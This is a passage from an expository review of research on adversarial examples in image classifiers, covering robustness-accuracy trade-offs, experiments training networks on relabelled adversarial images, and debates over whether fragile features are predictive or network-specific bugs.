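| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 added 11 points of robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy by less than two points. Raising it from 4 to 5 added only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy by 1.2. On a larger network, raising β from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy from 49.1% to 56.6% and reduced standard accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9%.

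The network may first give up features that are very fragile and add little accuracy, and later have to give up more useful ones. The figures fit this explanation but don't establish it, since they measure accuracy and not which features the network uses.

A very large β can make the network discard every predictive feature. Zhang and colleagues describe data on a line where the label alternates between intervals exactly as wide as the adversary's perturbation budget. The Bayes classifier makes no errors on unmodified inputs, but an adversary can fool it on every one. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, whether or not the inputs are attacked. As β grows, the solution moves from the Bayes classifier to the constant one.

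### What "maximising robustness" can mean

So far, robustness has meant accuracy at a fixed budget. Another goal is to maximize each input's margin, the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) proved that adversarial training with a fixed budget does not always increase the margin. A training step raises a lower bound on an input's margin if the budget is below the current margin. If the budget is above it, the step raises only an upper bound, and the margin itself may shrink.

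In one study on CIFAR-10, after training with a fixed ℓ2 budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the sampled training images had margins below 0.05, while some others had margins above 2.5. This suggests that fixed-budget training had in effect left the hard images unprotected. The study's proposed method trains each correctly classified image at its current margin, up to a cap, and reduced the share of images with margins below 0.05 to 20.4%.

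They also trained networks for different ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each one at a range of strengths. The last column below is for a network trained with their margin method, with the cap at 32/255.

| Attack budget | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 16/255 | Margin training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| 4/255 | 67.7% | 58.0% | 64.8% |
| 8/255 | 46.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 12/255 | 26.6% | 33.6% | 31.5% |
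| 16/255 | 12.3% | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| 24/255 | 1.6% | 7.0% | 4.8% |

Of the two fixed-budget networks, the one trained at 8/255 does better against attacks up to that size, and the one trained at 16/255 does better against larger attacks. The same crossover thus appears in real networks, which suggests that the 8/255 network keeps predictive features with small safety margins and that the 16/255 network relies on those features less.

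When a network was trained at a perturbation budget of 24/255 from the start, its accuracy on unmodified images was 10.9%, little better than guessing. When Ding and colleagues instead raised the budget gradually to 24/255, accuracy on unmodified images reached 58.4%. Both networks scored 9.7% under attacks of 24/255, so accuracy under those attacks couldn't distinguish the network that had learned useful features from the one that had learned almost none.

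In the example with x₁ and the weak features, margin training could drop the weak features, which fixed-budget training would keep. A classifier that uses only x₁ has a margin of 1 on 95% of inputs, whereas one that uses only the weak average has a typical margin of 0.03. Maximising the average margin therefore favours x₁, even if real attacks never exceed 0.01 and the weak features would add four points of robust accuracy. Capping each margin at 0.01 would favour the weak features instead.

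A stricter goal is to classify every training example correctly while withstanding the largest possible attack. In the example, this has the opposite effect and forces a linear classifier to keep the weak features, however small the resulting margin. Because x₁ is wrong on 5% of inputs, the classifier can get every training example right only if the weak features outweigh x₁ on those inputs.

For linear classifiers, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) found that adversarial training reaches this maximally robust solution only if the perturbation budget used in training equals the largest one the solution can withstand. That budget isn't known in advance, so finding it requires training several models. Adding a small explicit penalty on the weights reaches the same solution without the search. This approach did not work for neural networks on CIFAR-10,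 where shrinking the robustness term in TRADES made the network less robust. The most robust network for a given attack was the one trained with the same budget as the attack.

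## What shows that fragile features predict the labels of new images?

The theorems so far concern synthetic data built to contain a weak but predictive pattern. Photographs might contain no such pattern, and their adversarial examples might all exploit quirks of individual networks.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this possibility by training new networks on the adversarial changes. They built training sets in which, as far as possible, only fragile features were evidence for the correct class. Then they tested the new networks on ordinary photographs. Learning another network's quirks would not help here, because these photographs were unaltered.

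### Training on images with the wrong labels

For CIFAR-10 the procedure was as follows:

1. Train a network (a ResNet-50, a common image classifier) on the original images in the standard way.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and use PGD to find a small change that makes the network assign the image to that class.
3. Give the altered image the target class as its label, whatever it shows.
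4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on the original test images with their correct labels.

Each change had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, which is about two of the 255 brightness steps per value if spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. The altered images look almost the same as the originals, so to a person the training set seems full of wrong labels.

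Ilyas and colleagues made two versions of the training set. In one, the target class is random, so about one image in ten keeps its own class. In the other, the target is always the next class in the list, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer is labeled "dog". In this fixed-target version, the training images labeled "deer" are all cats, altered so that the source network classifies them as deer.

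They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups about a fifth of ImageNet's thousand classes into nine broader ones, such as dog, bird and insect. The table gives accuracy on the original test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

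Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is harder to judge because its classes are very uneven. Of its 203 underlying ImageNet classes, 118 are dogs, so if the test images follow those proportions, always answering "dog" would score 58%. But the training labels did little to encourage that answer, since only about a tenth of the images in the fixed-target set, the altered pictures of insects, are labelled "dog".

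The networks also reached 55% accuracy with random targets and 44% with fixed targets on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers later collected to resemble the original one. The result therefore does not depend on one heavily used set of test images.

The experiment has replicated well. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each independently reproduced it. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues replicated both versions on CIFAR-10, and Mouton and colleagues, using random targets, found accuracy well above chance on five sets of medical images.

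### Why a fixed target is the stricter test

The random-target version has a weakness. Before the attack, the random labels are uncorrelated with anything in the images. If the attack moves a robust feature even slightly towards the target class, that feature becomes weak evidence for the new label, and a network can learn from it.

For example, the faint tint from the first section has a usefulness of 0.80, and the marker pixel has a usefulness of 0.70. A change of 0.06 per pixel can move the tint by 1.20 and the marker by 0.12. If the attack moves both features as far as it can towards the target class, their correlations with the new labels, in the original units, are as follows.

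| Labels | Faint tint | Marker pixel |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, original images | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Random targets, altered images | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| Fixed targets (always the other class), altered images | 0.40 | −0.58 |

With random targets, the marker's correlation with the label is small but has the right sign. A classifier that used only the marker would get little more than half of the altered training images right, but it would learn which class the marker indicates. On unmodified images, where the correlation has its full strength, the same classifier would be right 85% of the time while relying entirely on a robust feature.

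With fixed targets, the marker still indicates the original class, which is now always the wrong answer. A network that relied on the marker would associate it with the wrong class and do worse than chance on ordinary images. The network can learn a correct association only from the tint, which the attack reversed. Accuracy above chance in this version is therefore much stronger evidence that fragile features predict labels, and is also harder to achieve because the robust features are misleading.

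In an appendix, Ilyas and colleagues measured which features the fixed-target network relied on by testing it twice on the same unmodified images, once with the true labels and once with every label moved to the next class. A network that had learned from fragile features would classify a deer as a deer, while one that had learned from robust features would classify a cat as a deer and so match the shifted labels. The network matched the true labels on 43.7% of images, the shifted labels on 16.2%, and neither on the remaining 40%.

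They then repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network as the source. Small changes usually can't make such a network choose the target class, so the altered images should contain few fragile features of that class. The new network matched the true labels on only 5.8% of images and the shifted labels on 65.5%. It had mostly learned the shifted labels, such as "deer" for cats, as a person would from the same pictures. Training on shifted labels therefore doesn't lead to correct answers by itself, and the result depends on what the attack put into the images.

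### How much robust evidence leaks in

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested whether robust features could explain part of the accuracy. Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten weighted sums of pixels, one for each class, as features. Because these features are linear, Goh could calculate their robustness exactly instead of relying on an attack to find the worst case. Goh then trained a linear classifier on each of the two altered datasets, using only these ten features, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

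The classifier trained on random targets was right 23.5% of the time, and the one trained on fixed targets 6.81% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Robust features therefore do leak into the random-target set, while in the fixed-target set they push the classifier toward wrong labels, as expected from the argument above.

Goh compares these figures with totals of 88% and 44%. The 44% matches the fixed-target result on CIFAR-10, but the random-target result is 63.3%, not 88%. The 88% is close to the 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet, a different set of images, and Goh doesn't explain the choice. The random-target network's 63.3% is about 53 points better than guessing, and Goh's ten features can reproduce 13.5 of those points. Leakage could therefore explain about a quarter of the improvement over guessing, compared with about a sixth if the total were 88%.

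The true share could be larger, since Goh used only linear features and calls the result a weak lower bound. The features of a deep robust network might recover more. The share could also be smaller, because Goh checked robustness only for changes of up to 0.25, half the limit that Ilyas and colleagues used when altering the images. Some of the ten features might count as fragile at the full limit.

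Another result in the original paper fits leakage. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with random targets, the new network still reached 25.2% accuracy. The attack could exploit few fragile features, so small shifts in robust features are a plausible source of that accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original group, agreed that leakage was a valid concern and said it was one reason they had built the fixed-target set. They still consider the random-target set useful because it shows that PGD alters features in the data and that networks can learn from images that look mislabelled. But the claim that fragile features alone are enough depends on the fixed-target set, and the comparison with shifted labels supports that claim. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so leakage may account for part of their result too.

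### Perturbations that teach nothing

Some adversarial perturbations contain nothing worth learning. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) found a way to make perturbations that fool one network but have almost no effect on others.

The method uses the attacked network and ten others with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. At each step, ordinary PGD changes the image to move the attacked network's prediction towards the target class. Nakkiran added a second term to the loss, which keeps the other ten networks assigning high probability to the original class. If a change reversed a pattern that networks generally use, it would affect those ten as well, and the second term would penalise it. The resulting change therefore mostly exploits peculiarities of the attacked network.

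Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation. All four attacks in the table fooled the source network at least 98% of the time. The second column shows how often the same perturbation also made a newly trained network predict the target class. The last two columns give the accuracy of networks trained on the altered, relabelled images.

| Perturbation | Fools a new network | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
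|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned only the shifted labels. The source network classified an altered cat as a deer, but the change did not help a new network recognise real deer. Such perturbations are bugs as Crawford and colleagues later defined the word.

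Crawford and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2026 and found another difference between the two kinds of perturbation. They altered test images with each kind, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. The network still assigned the target class to 95% of the images altered by ordinary PGD, but to only 4% of those altered with Nakkiran's method, 86% of which it again classified correctly. They add that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, since some fragile features may remain even in perturbations designed to avoid them.

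The rows for ordinary PGD also qualify the original result. In the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the network followed fragile features 43.7% of the time and robust ones 16.2%. In Nakkiran's ℓ2 version the two rates were close, and in the ℓ∞ version the network followed the robust features more often. Nakkiran used a smaller network, ten PGD steps instead of 100 and an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 instead of 0.5. When fragile and robust features conflict, which ones the network follows evidently depends on the attack and the training.

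Engstrom and colleagues argue that if PGD added only a small trace of fragile features, the new network would mostly use the robust ones, and that theirs did not. Their own numbers support this, but in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version the network did rely more on the robust features, which were misleading. Its accuracy on the true labels was still 23.7%, more than nine times as high as with perturbations that fool only one network, so it had learned something correct from fragile features.

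Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from predictive features, so removing the bugs from a network would not make it robust. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for a link between features and transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example for one network to fool another. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five network designs on the same fixed-target set. The source network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that reached higher accuracy on ordinary images. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they hardly transfer and a network learns almost nothing from them.

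Nakkiran also built a case where a network is fragile although the data seem to contain no fragile feature. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule can tell the two apart after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted almost all of 10,000 such images, including those with wrong labels, its predictions changed on nearly every test image after a change of only 0.01 per pixel. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, and became fragile by memorising the wrong labels.

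Nakkiran points out a practical consequence of the fixed-target result. If an attacker adds the same perturbations to the training images but leaves the labels correct, the experiment is the same except that the classes are renamed. The resulting network should therefore give the class before the correct one 43.7% of the time, such as "bird" for a cat. Someone checking the training set by eye would find nothing wrong with the images or labels.

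### Learning from another network's mistakes

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, to a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then used this network to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images, with the wrong labels, correctly classified 49.7% of the original test images.

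In another experiment, Wallace trained a network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and used it to label pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as digits, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels then classified real handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

Wallace's explanation is distillation, or training one network to imitate another. Even the source network's wrong answers contain information about how it classifies images, so a new network can learn part of its decision rule from them. On this view, the datasets of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of distillation, and the perturbations in them aren't necessary for learning.

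Wallace illustrates this with 32 random points in a square, each with a random label. A small network learned all 32 labels. Wallace then moved the points just far enough to change the network's answers and trained a second network on the moved points, labeled with those wrong answers. The second network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Since those labels were random, the second network had no real pattern to learn and could only have copied part of the first one's decision rule.

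Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network must be learning to use the same features as the source network, as they had proposed. It can't be copying the source network's weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. They give the example of a weak source network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on this mistake learns the same association, which is useful because many frogs do appear against green. They also note that the labels in Nakkiran's dataset agree with the source network's answers just as well, yet the new network learns nothing useful from them, so agreement with the source network is not enough to explain the result.

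The two explanations seem compatible. The new network's ability to recognise real deer does come from the source network, which learned it from correctly labelled images. But copying a decision rule gives high accuracy on new photographs only if the rule itself works on them. The experiment with random points doesn't test this, because Wallace measured accuracy on the same 32 points that the first network had memorised. Ilyas and colleagues measured it on images that neither network had trained on.

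Wallace's experiments do show that learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence of fragile features. A green background is a robust feature, and features like it may have caused many of his weak network's mistakes. The fixed-target set rules out this explanation more effectively. Its label is always the class after the one the picture shows, so any feature that survives the attack indicates the wrong answer.

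### Rebuilding images from a robust network's features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, building a training set with as few fragile features as possible. They started with an adversarially trained network and looked at its penultimate layer, the list of numbers from which the network computes its class scores. Writing g(x) for this list, they looked for a new image x_r that solves

$$\min_{x_r} \; \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

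The search started from a different, randomly chosen training image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps. The researchers gave the result the label of x. They had chosen the starting image independently of that label, so anything left over from it should not help predict the class. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from the penultimate layer of a standard network. They then trained networks on each set with standard training and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with and without ℓ2 attacks.

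| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on images rebuilt from the robust network produced a fairly robust classifier, even though its training included no attacks. The control produced almost no robustness, so rebuilding the images does not by itself explain the result. Fragility therefore depends at least partly on which features the training images contain. The result at 0.25 held up against stronger attacks, including PGD with up to 2,500 steps.

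Training on the rebuilt set still gives much lower robust accuracy than adversarial training, 48.2% compared with 82.5% at the smaller budget. Part of the gap arises because the test images look different from the rebuilt ones. Robust accuracy rose to 62.5% on test images rebuilt in the same way. But fragile features probably remain in the rebuilt images as well. Crawford and colleagues concluded that they do after repeating the experiment with a harder ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, where robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

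The control set's images look mostly like their random starting images, so most of the labels seem wrong to a person, yet a network trained on this set reached 87.7% accuracy. That accuracy can't be attributed to fragile features alone, because the search was not limited to small changes and could have added robust features too.

The fixed-target result remains the clearest evidence. A network reached 43.7% accuracy on new photographs, where guessing would give 10%, even though the robust features in its training images indicated the wrong class. Fragile features in CIFAR-10 therefore predict the labels of new images well enough for accuracy well above chance. The misleading robust features probably lowered the 43.7%, so it doesn't measure how accurate a classifier could be with fragile features alone. Leakage probably raised the 63.3% for random targets.

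These experiments also do not show that high accuracy requires fragile features, since robust ones may carry much of the same information. The adversarially trained network in the table classified 90.8% of ordinary images correctly, so whatever information it gave up would have added at most a few percentage points of accuracy.

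## Do fragile features belong to the images or to the way classifiers are trained?

Photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the label, but the training method, and even the random starting weights, affect which of those patterns a network uses. In the experiments with relabelled images, the source network and the new network were both trained to predict labels (supervised training), so those experiments alone can't show whether fragile features are useful to networks trained in other ways.

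### Training without labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared supervised training with three self-supervised methods, in which a network learns from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains the network to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise.

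They built a robust and a fragile version of both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They rebuilt each image by the method of Ilyas and colleagues, starting from a randomly chosen image and using an adversarially trained supervised network for the robust version and a standard one for the fragile version. They then trained a self-supervised network on each version, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its representations, using the labels of the altered images. They tested the classifiers on ordinary images.

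The methods differ in accuracy even on ordinary data, so Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy when trained on the original images. The table shows the lowest of these ratios across the four methods.

| Dataset | Robust version | Fragile version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

On the fragile version of Tiny-ImageNet, supervised training kept 64.5% of its usual accuracy, while the diffusion model kept 14.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one training method, not "real" features.

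Their figures support a weaker claim. A ratio of 0.307 on CIFAR-10 is better than guessing if the method's accuracy on ordinary data was at least 33%. On Tiny-ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.5%, a ratio of 0.134 is better than guessing for any method with an ordinary accuracy above 4%. Some of this may come from robust features that leaked into the images, but the fragile versions were of some use to all four methods.

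The comparison also put the fragile version at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues limited each change to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 when they built the fragile images, but set no limit for the robust ones. A robust image labeled "deer" can therefore look like a deer, while a fragile one still looks like the truck or cat it started as. Supervised training pushes a network to use the faint pattern added to the fragile image, because nothing else in the image fits the label. A self-supervised network is trained without labels and mostly learns to represent the truck. The linear classifier can then use the faint pattern only if the frozen network happens to have preserved it.

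A rough calculation for masked image modelling illustrates how weak the incentive is. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the squared deviations in a typical image add up to about 190 over its 3,072 values. A change of norm 0.5 has a squared norm of 0.25, so a network that reconstructed everything except that change would miss about 0.1% of the total. A pattern can thus predict the label well but have almost no effect on another training objective.

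Li and colleagues liken fragile features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker adds to the training images of one class so that the network associates the pattern with that class. The comparison is imperfect because learning fragile features helps the network classify ordinary test images, as the fixed-target experiment showed. Learning a backdoor pattern doesn't help, since those images don't contain it.

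### Self-supervised networks are fragile too

In an appendix, Li and colleagues extracted fragile features from the self-supervised networks. They changed random noise slightly so that the network would respond to it as it would to a particular photograph. Then they trained all four kinds of network on the resulting images. The table shows the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

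| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked image | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each kind of feature was most useful to the method it came from, though contrastive learning did almost as well as masked image modelling with the masked-image features. This fits the view that each method has its own shortcuts. But the 60.0% counts against the idea that fragile features predict labels only because labels shaped them. The features distinguished the classes even though neither the contrastive network nor the search for the changes used labels. When the search started from photographs instead of noise, the figure was 41.8%.

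Li and colleagues also report that adversarial examples transfer well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Part of that gap depends on how the attack works. An attack on the contrastive loss lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. The same attack without the image alterations and extra output layer used in contrastive training lowered it to 59.8%. A simpler attack, which only pushed the image's representation away from its original value, lowered it to 33.2%, and an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between training methods "is not absolute".

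Larger networks are also fragile. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) attacked seven self-supervised networks and one supervised network on ImageNet, all with the same ResNet-50 design. The supervised network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to an average of 34.5% across the attacks, a relative loss of 55%. The self-supervised networks lost between 46% and 57%. Most did somewhat better than the supervised one, but none was close to robust. The experiment shows that fragility doesn't require training on labels, but it did not test whether the attacks changed predictive features.

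Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer an explanation of adversarial examples that doesn't involve predictive features. They start from random noise, adjust it until a network confidently assigns it to a class, and estimate how many dimensions the resulting images span. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these images spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class spanned about 10 by the same measure. If the region for "cat" spans almost all the dimensions of image space, every picture of a dog lies close to it.

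The same was true of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The images it matched strongly to a caption spanned more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and the number was about the same for a caption of random letters as for a meaningful one. No pattern in photographs could predict a gibberish caption, so the size of these regions must come largely from the network. But geometry alone can't explain the fixed-target result. If adversarial changes were merely short steps into an enormous region, a new network trained on the altered images would not learn to recognise real deer.

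### Separating features from bugs

Both explanations could be right about different attacks. Crawford and colleagues devised a way to tell attacks that change predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit one network's blind spots. They train four more networks with the same design and data as the attacked one but different starting weights, and average their class probabilities. Writing f̃ for this average, they score a successful attack on an image x by

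$$\mathrm{JS}_\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\text{average JS for unmodified images of the two classes}},$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon distance, measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. A score near 1 means that the other networks respond as if the image had really changed class. If the score is near 0, they hardly respond, and the attack has found a bug.

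Crawford and colleagues applied this to two CIFAR-10 networks, a standard one and one adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255. In the table, "Low scores" is the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10.

| Attack budget | Standard: robust accuracy | Standard: low scores | Adversarial: robust accuracy | Adversarial: low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
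| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

On the standard network, weak attacks mostly exploited bugs, but at 8/255 almost every successful attack changed features. The same was true of the robust network only at about four times that budget. The change was gradual, though. At 16/255, robust accuracy had already fallen to 14.2%, and three quarters of the successful attacks scored above 0.10. That threshold is low, so some of those attacks probably combined a small change in features with a bug.

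In a second measurement, Crawford and colleagues searched for the smallest change that fooled the attacked network, following the gradients of the other four so that the search would favour features that the networks share. The change averaged about 3/255 for the standard network and 13/255 for the robust one, which is above the training budget of 8/255. We would expect this if adversarial training removes features that fail within the budget and leaves those that fail a little beyond it.

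Bugs and fragile features also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs the network's weights instead of the images during training. At a budget of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of low scores from 64.3% to 27.8%. The smallest feature-changing perturbation stayed at about 3/255. SAM made the network less prone to bugs, but its features were as fragile as before. Higher robust accuracy alone therefore does not show that a network has stopped using fragile features.

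The score can rule out a quirk of one set of weights, but not a quirk of supervised training. Crawford and colleagues compare networks of one design, trained in one way, so the score would count a weakness they all share as a feature of the data. Li and colleagues suspect this kind of weakness. Crawford and colleagues also warn that the score may fail for designs whose results vary a lot between training runs.

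Some fragile features may not be predictive. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the random-target experiment with small classifiers that separate drones from everything else. New classifiers trained on images altered by the strongest attack did no better than chance on ordinary images, and weaker attacks gave better results. But the strongest attack could change each pixel by half the full brightness range, so the failure is weak evidence about small perturbations.

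### Why robust images can teach fragile features

If fragile features belonged entirely to the images, removing them from the training set would be enough to produce a robust classifier. Images rebuilt from a robust network were meant to exclude these features, but when Crawford and colleagues trained a network on these images in the standard way, its robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 2.0%. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in a network trained on such images, which reached 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. They concluded that the data can't be the only source of fragility.

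Crawford and colleagues used their score to test whether attacks on the new networks changed fragile features or exploited bugs. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, so most changed features. The researchers then rebuilt the images again, this time from the representations of the network trained on the first rebuilt set. The results looked like their random starting images, as they do when the source is a standard network, which suggests that the new network had learned fragile features from images meant to exclude them.

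Their explanation is that a training set doesn't determine how a network computes its features. If the rebuilt images contain clear outlines of dogs, a network could detect an outline by averaging along its whole length or by reacting strongly to fine detail at a few points. Both methods predict "dog" equally well on these images. Only the first would survive an attack, but standard training doesn't favor it over the second.

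Training choices unrelated to attacks can also affect robustness, even when the images stay the same. Li and colleagues trained supervised networks on one set of rebuilt images, with and without data augmentation. Adding random flips, crops and colour changes raised robust accuracy under an ℓ2 attack from 8.2% to 20.8%, while standard accuracy rose only from 77.8% to 82.5%.

### Fragile parts of robust patterns

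In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argued that many fragile features respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features detect. For example, a robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog, and a fragile one to the texture of its nose. The alternative is that fragile features respond to artefacts, which are patterns that happen to accompany a class in the dataset but are unrelated to the visible object.

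To make networks rely on fragile features, Springer and colleagues trained them on relabelled adversarial images, with random and fixed targets. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from robust networks, where only robust features should predict the label. A network that had learned only unrelated artefacts should fail on these images. The last two columns show results for images rebuilt from networks trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1/4 and 1.

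| Dataset | Training targets | Ordinary images | Rebuilt, 1/4 | Rebuilt, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 46.8% | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed | 21.9% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9 | Random | 49.2% | 24.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9 | Fixed | 38.3% | 21.8% | 23.7% |

All the results are above chance, which Springer and colleagues define as 10% for CIFAR-10 and 11.1% for the nine classes of ImageNet-9. They infer that the networks' fragile features overlap with robust patterns. In the fixed-target rows, the robust features should mislead the network, so leakage can't easily explain the result.

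The evidence is suggestive but not strong. On CIFAR-10, the fixed-target network beat guessing by only about three points. ImageNet-9 has the same nine classes as Restricted ImageNet, and if its test set contains as many dogs, 11.1% is too low a baseline. Crawford and colleagues' later result raises a more basic problem. If rebuilt images still contain fragile features, a network could score above chance by recognising those features, whether or not they belong to any robust pattern.

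If Springer and colleagues are right, discarding fragile features reduces accuracy less than it seems to. A network that ignores the texture of a dog's nose can still recognise the dog by its shape. It loses accuracy only on images where the texture would have corrected a mistake about the shape. Discarding an unrelated artefact loses more, because no robust feature contains the same evidence. The model of Tsipras and colleagues describes this second situation, because its weak features are independent of x₁ given the label. To the extent that fragile and robust features in photographs mislead a classifier on the same images, the model overestimates how much accuracy is lost by discarding the fragile ones.

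The overlap would also make it hard to edit images so that they keep one kind of feature and lose the other, since an image of a whole dog includes the nose. We then have to choose between them through the training objective, which determines how the network responds to the pattern.

### Different networks, different fragile features

A large pattern has many small parts, so two networks could rely on different parts and be equally accurate. Springer and colleagues found signs of this when they tested a standard CIFAR-10 network on images rebuilt from other networks. The standard network correctly classified 58.3% of the images rebuilt from another standard network, 79.9% of those from a slightly robust network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1/16, and 56.3% of those from a network trained with a budget of 1. Standard networks thus seem to share more features with a slightly robust network than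 with one another.

Springer and colleagues therefore expected attacks built on a slightly robust network to transfer better, and found that they did. The improvement was small when any wrong answer counted as success, but large when the attack had to make the target network predict a particular wrong class.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested the idea on ImageNet with 36 network designs, including vision transformers. Attacks made using standard networks reduced the accuracy of other standard networks to 32.9% on average, and attacks made using adversarially trained networks reduced it to 26.6%. The difference was much larger when the targets were adversarially trained: their accuracy fell to 48.1% under attacks from standard networks and 13.2% under attacks from adversarially trained ones. This agrees with the claim that robust networks have more features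 in common. However, the attack budget was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, so many of these attacks may have changed features that count as robust at 4/255.

The sensitivities that networks share also depend on their training history. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that attacks transfer more readily between faked-image detectors with the same pretraining. Later training did not erase the sensitivities that the detectors had inherited. A shared network design mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another.

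Fragile cues also lead different networks to misclassify different ordinary images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared standard and robust networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. With a ResNet-50 and an ℓ2 budget of 1, the standard network alone was right on 10.0% of the images, and the robust network alone on 4.3%. The paper attributes the 4.3% to fragile cues that mislead the standard network. Removing fine detail restored the correct answer for up to 31.8% of those images.

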